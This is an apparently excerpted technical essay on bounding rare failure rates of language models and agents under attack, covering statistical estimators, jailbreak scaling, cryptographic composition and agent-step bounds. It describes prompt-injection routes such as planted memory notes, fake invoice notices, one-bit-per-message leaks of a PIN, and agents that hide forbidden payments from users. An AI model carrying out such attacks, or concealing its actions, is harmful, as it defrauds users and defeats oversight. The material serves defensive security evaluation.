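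*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which studies repeated jailbreak attempts, makes the general point that N tries count as N only if they are different, which requires either the attack or the target to vary at random. The paper recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by N. A result near 1 means that the tries were different.

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded also makes errors. If it recognises only half of the successes, the limit after 1,000 clean tests doubles to 0.6%. If it never recognises a certain kind of success, such as a secret leaked in paraphrase, no number of tests can put an upper limit on how often that kind occurs. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user, so an agent that made a forbidden payment but told the user about it was counted as resisting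 the attack. False positives matter more as the true rate falls. If a judge wrongly reports a success once in 10,000 tests, a tester can't measure a true rate of one in a million.

Finally, the tester has to choose n in advance. Suppose a defence lets through 0.4% of attacks. A run of 1,000 tests will then be clean, with no successful attacks, 1.8% of the time. A developer who repeats the run up to 20 times has a 31% chance of getting a clean one. If the developer publishes only that run, readers will wrongly conclude that the rate is at most 0.3%.

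### Importance sampling

Some methods use n tests to estimate probabilities far below 1/n. They do this by making an assumption about the tail, the rare cases that the tests didn't reach.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a model would choose a particular next token when its input is random text from a specified distribution. Plain sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because in both cases the token almost always never appears in the samples.

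1. Choose a second distribution, q, under which the event is more common than under the original distribution, p.
2. Draw texts from q and run the model on them.
3. Give each success the weight p(text)/q(text), and each failure the weight zero.
4. Average the weights.

For example, if 1% of the texts from q succeed, and each of those is 10,000 times more likely under q than under p, the estimate is 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every successful text. The estimate from a single run can still be far too low if q rarely produces some of the successful texts that contribute much to the true probability.

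Wu and Hilton used the model's internals to find tokens that made the target output more likely. One version adjusted each position in the text separately, and the other took a random walk that replaced one token at a time. They tested both on three small models with one, two and four layers. The target outputs had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured beforehand with 4.3 billion samples. They gave each estimator about 65,000 model calls.

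Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. On the four-layer model, the random walk had an average loss of 1.48, compared with 2.62 for always guessing the best constant. An estimate that is about four times too low, or 11 times too high, has a loss of 1.48. These scores overstate the method's accuracy, because they first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer would not have those probabilities.

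Importance sampling has to find texts that cause the event, which may be infeasible. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. They therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal values. They split each text's values into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes the two parts are independent. The loss on the four-layer model was 2.16, and more samples did not close the gap with importance sampling, so the assumption was probably wrong.

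Two papers from 2026 apply importance sampling to harmful outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* draws answers from a copy of the model steered towards unsafe behaviour. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues change the model's weights until the event becomes common, while penalising changes that would make the estimate unstable. They tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller model, using 128 samples per estimate after training, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average.

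Both methods hold the input fixed and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to the event. A developer could use them to measure how often one known malicious email would succeed, but they don't search for a more effective one.

### Multilevel splitting

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) breaks one rare event into several common ones. The method needs a score for how close an input is to causing a failure, where zero or above means failure.

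1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the scores reach, and discard the other inputs.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and change each copy through many small random steps that keep it above the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

Splitting multiplies together the fractions of samples that survive each round, so nine rounds in which a tenth survive give an estimate of 10⁻⁹. Webb and colleagues tested it on 500 properties of a small network that predicts car collisions. Formal verification had shown that 172 of the properties could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172 and none for the rest. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting.

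The method works if inputs with high scores lead towards the failures. If a failure is isolated among inputs with low scores, each round moves the search away from it. This could be a problem for prompt injection, because an email that fails to hijack an assistant may give no sign of how close it came to succeeding.

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the internal values of Wu and Hilton's small models. Their method did better than the older extrapolation method when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, except on the two-layer model, where the results were nearly the same. The older method did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method relies on a distribution fitted to the model's internal values, and a poor fit biases the estimate.

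*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a similar series of levels to commercial models. It estimates probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴ with at most 1,900 evaluations of GPT-5.4 and 3,700 of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates depend strongly on which other model defines the distribution of prompts. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates jailbreak probabilities, had only about 2,000 harmful behaviours, including variants, and describes this as too few to model the users of a real system. It leaves the share of attackers among users as an adjustable number.

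### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Some queries are more likely than others to produce a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability for each query in a test set, then use the ten highest estimates to forecast the highest probability in a larger set.

The forecast uses a result from extreme-value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. If the tail has a certain common shape, called Gumbel, then −ln(−ln p), where p is the highest success probability among the queries, rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Each tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries works once in a million tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The base-10 exponent goes from −6 to −4, a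 factor of two thirds. The forecast exponent is then −2.67 for 10,000 queries, or about one in 460, and −1.78 for 100,000 queries, or about one in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores was too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

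The forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution, and that nobody adapts their queries to the model. Each forecast is also sensitive to the particular test set because it uses only ten values.

### The power law for repeated tries

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, repeated 159 harmful requests with random changes, such as scrambled letters and capitals, until the model complied. With 10,000 tries per request, they succeeded on 89% of the requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of requests that succeeded within N tries, ASR, roughly followed

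−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ

where a and b depend on the model and the type of input. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and forecast the results for up to 10,000. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the curve by differences between requests. The easy ones succeed early and leave the hard ones, so progress slows down. If the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share that still fail after N tries is approximately

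(share that fail after n tries) × (n/N)^α

where α describes how many requests have success probabilities close to zero. If half the requests fail after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 20% will fail after 1,000. Feng and colleagues forecast 1,000 tries from 100 with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. It also suggests that the switch to faster growth that other researchers reported at large N may come from their small datasets. A few hundred requests include few of the hardest ones, and long-range forecasts depend on those.

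### An attacker outside the sampled distribution

These methods estimate an average over some distribution of random texts, generated queries or scrambled requests. Suppose the true average over a distribution D is P, and an attacker draws texts from a different distribution. If no text is more than M times as likely to come from the attacker as from D, the attacker succeeds with probability at most M × P, because each text adds at most M times as much to the attacker's average as to D's. With P = 10⁻⁹ and M = 1,000, this bound is one in a million.

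This bound would be useful if spammers changed their habits gradually, but an attacker who finds one text that works can send that text every time. M is then one divided by the text's probability under D. If D picks 20 tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, every text has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so M is 10¹⁰⁰. The bound is at least 1, and so uninformative, unless P is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

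Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution D wide enough to give some probability to every input a model could meet in use, then estimating the probability P that the model does something catastrophic on an input drawn from D. In principle, this would cover every attacker. If an attack text that always works has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under D, then P must be at least 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a smaller P would show that no such text exists. For an email of 260 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, P would have to be below 10⁻¹³⁰⁰. But researchers have checked these estimators on language models only down to about 10⁻⁹. Webb and colleagues concede that their method may not work against an effective adversary, because failures could be too rare under the chosen distribution for it to find.

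## Adding up security guarantees over the steps of an agent

An exact success rate for one malicious email would not be enough to determine the risk of using an agent, because an agent reads many texts and takes many actions in a single task. Cryptographers face a similar problem when a scheme that protects one message has to protect a trillion. They have a standard proof that extends the guarantee, but they also know of schemes for which the extension fails.

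### From one message to many

In the game with q ciphertexts instead of one, the attacker submits q pairs of messages. The challenger encrypts either the first message of every pair or the second of every pair, and the attacker tries to tell which. If no attacker within the budget has an advantage above ε for a single pair, the hybrid argument uses this to bound the advantage for q pairs, by placing a series of imaginary games between the two real ones.

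In game H₀, the challenger encrypts the first message of every pair. In H₁, it switches to the second message for pair 1 only. In H₂, it switches for pairs 1 and 2, and so on up to H_q, where it encrypts the second message of every pair. If P_i is the probability that the attacker outputs 1 in game H_i, its advantage is

P_q − P₀ = (P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (P_q − P_(q−1))

Each game differs from the next in a single ciphertext. If the attacker behaved differently in H₄ and H₅, a reduction could use the attacker to break one encryption. The reduction would make all the other ciphertexts itself, put its challenge ciphertext fifth, and output the attacker's answer. The attacker's advantage in distinguishing each game from the next is therefore at most ε, and its total advantage is at most qε.

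If ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the attacker sees about a trillion (2⁴⁰) ciphertexts, the bound qε is 2⁻⁶⁰. In the asymptotic version, the number of ciphertexts q grows at most polynomially with the security parameter, and a negligible function multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible. With an ε of 0.1%, the bound reaches 1 after 1,000 messages and guarantees nothing.

The reduction has to be able to make the other ciphertexts. In public-key encryption anyone can make them, so security for one ciphertext implies security for many. This implication doesn't hold for the one-time pad, as LibreTexts' *One Time Security Implies Many Time Security* points out. A reduction that doesn't know the pad can't encrypt further messages with it, so the proof fails. The earlier attack on a reused pad showed that the scheme is also insecure in this case.

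The guarantee for one use also has to be of the right kind. Bellare, Boldyreva and Micali (2000) discuss plain RSA with the exponent 3, which encrypts m as the remainder of m³ after division by the receiver's modulus N. Recovering m from one such ciphertext is believed infeasible. But if a sender encrypts the same m for three people whose moduli N₁, N₂ and N₃ share no factors, an eavesdropper can combine the three ciphertexts into the remainder of m³ after division by N₁N₂N₃. Since m is smaller than each modulus, m³ is smaller than their product, so this remainder is m³ itself, and its cube root is m. The hybrid argument doesn't apply because the original guarantee covered only the recovery of a whole message, not an attacker's ability to tell two chosen messages apart.

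Authors often shorten the argument to the claim that if each game is indistinguishable from the next, the first is indistinguishable from the last. Fischlin and Mittelbach (2021), in *An Overview of the Hybrid Argument*, warn that this version hides difficulties. Suppose the security parameter is n, there are n steps between games, and an attacker can tell H_(i−1) from H_i perfectly when n = i and not at all otherwise. For any fixed i, the gap is negligible because it is zero once n passes i. But for every n, step n has a gap of 1. The proof therefore needs a single bound that covers all the steps at once, and so does a proof that adds up guarantees over an agent's steps.

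### Schemes that are safe alone and unsafe together

The hybrid argument covers many uses of one scheme, but real systems combine different schemes. Canetti, in *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols*, starts with a secure protocol that lets two people agree on a secret key, and adds an instruction that the receiver must reply "yes" to any message that equals the key and "no" to any other. On its own, the new protocol is just as secure, because nobody can guess the key.

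Now one of the two uses the key as a one-time pad to send either "buy" or "sell". An attacker XORs the ciphertext with "buy" and sends the result to the other person. If the order was "buy", the result is the key and the reply is "yes". If it was "sell", the reply is "no". Each part was secure alone, but combining them lets the attacker learn the order with one query.

Two copies of the same protocol can also interfere with each other. In another of Canetti's examples, a prover sends a puzzle that only provers can solve, and the verifier sends back a proposed solution and a puzzle of its own. If the solution is right, the prover reveals a secret, and otherwise it solves the verifier's puzzle. A single run is harmless because the verifier can't solve the prover's puzzle. But a verifier with two runs open at once can send the puzzle from the second run as its own puzzle in the first, then use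 the prover's solution to get the secret in the second.

Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, gives a definition that excludes such failures. It compares the real protocol with an ideal process, in which all participants hand their inputs to an incorruptible trusted party, who computes the outputs and returns them. An extra program, the environment, represents everything else in the system. It chooses the participants' inputs, sees their outputs, and exchanges messages with the attacker throughout the run. Its task is to tell which of two situations it is in:

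- the real protocol is running, with an attacker
- the ideal process is running, with a simulator, a program that tries to imitate the attacker using only what the trusted party lets it learn

A protocol meets the definition if, for every attacker against the protocol, there is a simulator against the trusted party, and no efficient environment can tell the two apart. The simulator could then achieve against the trusted party anything the attacker can achieve against the protocol.

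The protocol with the yes-or-no reply fails this test. In the ideal process, the trusted party gives both people a random key and tells the simulator nothing about it. The environment sees the key as an output and sends in either that key or a random string. The real protocol always replies correctly, but the simulator has to guess the reply.

The composition theorem then lets a designer build a large system as though trusted parties existed, then replace each one with a protocol that meets the definition. No efficient environment can distinguish the two systems, even when any number of copies run at once alongside protocols the designer didn't anticipate. An older definition lets the environment exchange messages with the attacker only before and after the run. It gives the same assurance when runs don't overlap, but can fail with as few as two overlapping runs. The newer definition is harder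 to meet, and for some tasks it requires a trusted set-up.

In the basic theorem, the copies of the trusted party run independently. Cases where several protocols share a secret or a random string need further theorems. *State Separation for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs* (Brzuska, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar separation in game-based proofs. Each component is code with private variables that other components can reach only through named operations. In one of the paper's proofs, one component delivers a key and another uses it to encrypt. The proof first replaces the delivered key with a random one, then applies the encryption guarantee, which assumes a random key. The errors from the two steps add up.

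An agent has no such separation, because everything it reads goes into one context that all its later steps also read. *AgentSecBench* includes a comparison with an ideal process, in which an oracle receives the user's request and the permitted content but never the planted instructions. However, it compares only how often one fixed violation occurs in the two cases. An environment in Canetti's sense may use any difference between them, so a small gap in this comparison isn't enough to apply the composition theorem.

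### The first failure in a run of forty steps

A simpler calculation works for agents. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps, a rule decides after each step whether the agent has done something forbidden, and the run fails if any step does. Every failed run has exactly one first failure, so

P(run fails) = P(first failure at step 1) + … + P(first failure at step 40)

For the first failure to happen at step t, the run must get that far without failing and then fail:

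P(first failure at t) = P(no failure before t) × P(failure at t, given no failure before t)

The first factor is at most 1, so if the second is at most ε at every step, the whole run fails with probability at most 40ε.

At 0.1% per step, the bound over 40 steps is 4%. A developer who wants at most 1% for the whole run needs at most 0.025% per step. The proof doesn't assume that the steps are independent. The same condition also permits multiplying the chances of surviving each step, which gives 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or 3.9%, so the simple sum is only slightly looser here.

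Steps that can't fail add nothing to the bound. If ordinary code lets the agent make payments or send messages in only six of the 40 steps, and nothing else counts as a failure, then at 0.1% per step the bound drops from 4% to 0.6%. Isolation can therefore remove terms from the sum, whereas a learned defence can only make them smaller.

The second factor is the difficult one, because its bound at step 30 has to hold whatever happened in the first 29 steps, as long as none of it counted as a failure. The attacker influences which histories occur, so the developer has to allow for the worst one the attacker can produce, even though an average over the histories that actually occur would be enough in principle.

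### Rates measured from a fresh start

Benchmarks usually start an agent on a new task and plant one injection, so they measure the failure rate when the history is nearly empty. By step 30, the context may contain several of the attacker's texts and the agent's replies to them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent obeys a planted payment request in 0.1% of fresh runs, but in 20% of runs where it has already read a fake notice naming the attacker as the new contact for invoices. Reading the notice breaks no rule. Adding the fresh-run rate of 0.1% for each of the two steps gives 0.2%, but an attacker who sends the notice and then the request succeeds about 20% of the time.

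Jain and colleagues staged battles between language models and found that history can matter a great deal. In their control experiment, attackers succeeded only if they could see what had happened in earlier rounds.

The defending model had no memory in those battles, so only the attacker's history mattered. A longer history can also help the defender. Attacks succeeded less often when the defender's context included the earlier attempts, perhaps because repeated attempts are easier to recognise. The published figures for Claude Opus 5 also stay within the sum. Adding up its single-attempt attack success rate over 15 attempts gives 3.0%, and the reported rate over 15 attempts was 2.0%.

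A developer can avoid the condition on histories by testing complete runs. *AgentDojo*, for example, counts how many attacks succeed over a whole task. About 300 independent clean runs would support a limit of 1% for the whole run, whereas a limit of 0.025% for each step takes about 12,000 clean tests per step. But the whole-run limit holds only for runs of that length and for the average attack in the test, and it can't be used to calculate the risk of a run twice as long.

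The sum can also overstate the danger, because it counts a run as lost at the first forbidden step, while some attacks succeed only if the agent carries out several steps correctly. If an attack needs five steps and the agent manages each with probability one half, given that it managed the previous ones, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. *WASP* found this kind of protection by incompetence in browser agents.

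### Poisoned memory and permitted actions

Many agents keep notes between tasks. Suppose an injected email makes an agent save the note "invoices from this sender need no approval". Saving a note is normal, so the rule records no failure in that run. A week later the user asks the agent to pay outstanding invoices, and the agent treats the note as its own.

The sum for the second run is correct only if its per-step bounds hold for every note an attacker could have planted. Starting a new session clears the context but not the memory, so adding up the bounds for clean sessions doesn't help. The developer could count saving untrusted text as a failure in itself. The sum would then include the step where the damage began, but an agent under that rule couldn't save a supplier's new telephone number from an email.

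Adding up per-step probabilities also misses harm that comes from several permitted actions together. If a policy allows payments of up to $500, an agent can make 40 payments of $500 and lose $20,000 without breaking it. The probability of breaking the policy is zero at every step, and so is the sum, because the policy doesn't limit total spending.

A better rule can sometimes fix this. If the rule applies to the whole record so far and forbids total payments above $1,000, any run that breaks it has a first step at which the total passes the limit, and the proof works again. The proof also works for any other harm that shows up in the record of a single run, as long as someone has described that harm in the rule.

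Leaks of private data are harder, because each run can look normal on its own. An injection could leak one bit per message in the earlier example of a plan that sends an outsider a 1 or a 0. Fourteen messages can carry a four-digit PIN, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. A rule that inspects the messages, separately or together, finds only ones and zeros. A secrecy definition detects the leak by comparing runs with different PINs. A developer who allows one bit per step has to add up the leaked bits as well as the probabilities.

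### A module that proposes and a module that checks

Two theorems for AI systems combine guarantees from separate parts within one step. One, from the AIOracle framework, which scores results with the predicate φ, covers a system where a creative module proposes a result and a checking module accepts or rejects it. The system returns the result if the checker accepts it and nothing otherwise. The theorem splits φ into two requirements, such as usefulness for the creative module and harmlessness for the checker. If each module is complete and secure for its own requirement, the combined system is complete and secure for both.

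The theorem is stated without numbers, but its proof supplies them. If the modules are p₁-complete and p₂-complete, the combination is at least (p₁ + p₂ − 1)-complete. If attackers have an advantage of at most ε₁ against one module and ε₂ against the other, they make the combination fail with probability at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂)

If both modules are 0.99-complete and both advantages are 0.001, the limit is 2.2%, of which ordinary errors account for 2.0 percentage points. In cryptography such errors are usually negligible and can be left out of the limit, but they are not negligible for any language model.

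The errors add because each module enforces a different requirement. The second module doesn't correct the first one's mistakes, so the checker doesn't reduce the number of useless answers.

The proof is a sketch, and it leaves out a case. Suppose the creative module always finds a free meeting room by deleting somebody else's booking, and the checker correctly rejects this every time. Both modules are perfect by their own standards, but the user never gets a room. If φ counts an empty result as useless, the combination is 0-complete, although the formula gives 1. The theorem holds if φ accepts an empty result whenever the checker was right to reject. But then an attacker who only wants to stop the assistant from working can never win by provoking rejections, although the framework's security game was supposed to cover such attacks.

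The reduction also takes a lot of computation, because it trains and runs a copy of the creative module to turn an attack on the combination into an attack on the checker. This makes no difference if the definition allows any polynomial-time attacker. If the definition instead sets a concrete limit on the attacker's computation, the checker's guarantee has to hold against attackers with enough computation to train the creative module.

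The theorem covers a single query, but it can extend to a run of several. If the game lets the attacker write the whole context, the bound covers any history the attacker can construct. It therefore meets the condition for the first-failure sum, at least for histories the attacker can write without knowing a secret. With the example figures, 40 steps at 2.2% each give an upper bound of 88% for the whole run.

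### Multiplying by a validator's miss rate

*AgentSecBench* has a theorem in which probabilities multiply. It starts from whether the defence removes the planted marker or forbidden tool name before the model reads the text. If the string is still visible, the channel is open. The theorem uses four quantities:

- q, the probability that the channel stays open
- p, the probability of a violation when it is open
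- δ, a limit on the probability of a violation when it is closed, which requires the model to produce the string without having read it
- r, the probability that a validator, which inspects proposed actions before they run, misses a violation

The probability that a forbidden action is carried out is then at most

r × (q × p + (1 − q) × δ)

The proof splits the runs into open and closed ones and multiplies by the validator's miss rate. Multiplying is valid here because harm occurs only if the model proposes a forbidden action and the validator misses it.

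For the pattern filter, *AgentSecBench* reports an open channel in 45.8% of attack runs and a violation rate of 6.2% in those runs. Their product is 2.9%, but the reported overall violation rate is 4.2%. The mismatch comes from how the 6.2% was averaged, not from an error in the proof. The filter left the channel open in 6 runs of the instruction game, with no violations, and in 16 runs of the confidentiality game, with two violations. The 6.2% is the average of the two games' rates, 0% and 12.5%. Pooling the runs gives 2 violations in 22, or 9.1%, and 45.8% of 9.1% is 4.2%.

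The experiment indicates how good a validator would have to be, but it doesn't measure r, because it ran no validator and each run was a single response. Without a defence, the models proposed the forbidden tool in 15 of 16 attacks, so a validator could miss only about one violation in 3,750 to reach 0.025% per step. The combined defence closed the channel in all 48 of its attack runs and had no violations. If those runs were independent, δ could still be as high as 6%, in which case the validator could miss about one violation in 240.

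In these calculations, r must be the miss rate on the violations that the attack produces. A validator tested on a standard collection of forbidden actions may do much worse on actions that an attacker has chosen to look harmless. The difference can be large, as with two of the correlated judges that Yang tested, which each missed about half of the actions that got past the other. The miss rate must also hold at step 30, when a validator that reads the agent's context may have read the attacker's texts too.

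Ordinary code that compares each tool call with a fixed list avoids both problems, because its answer doesn't depend on anything the attacker wrote earlier. It catches every call the list forbids, but the 40 payments of $500 would still go through.
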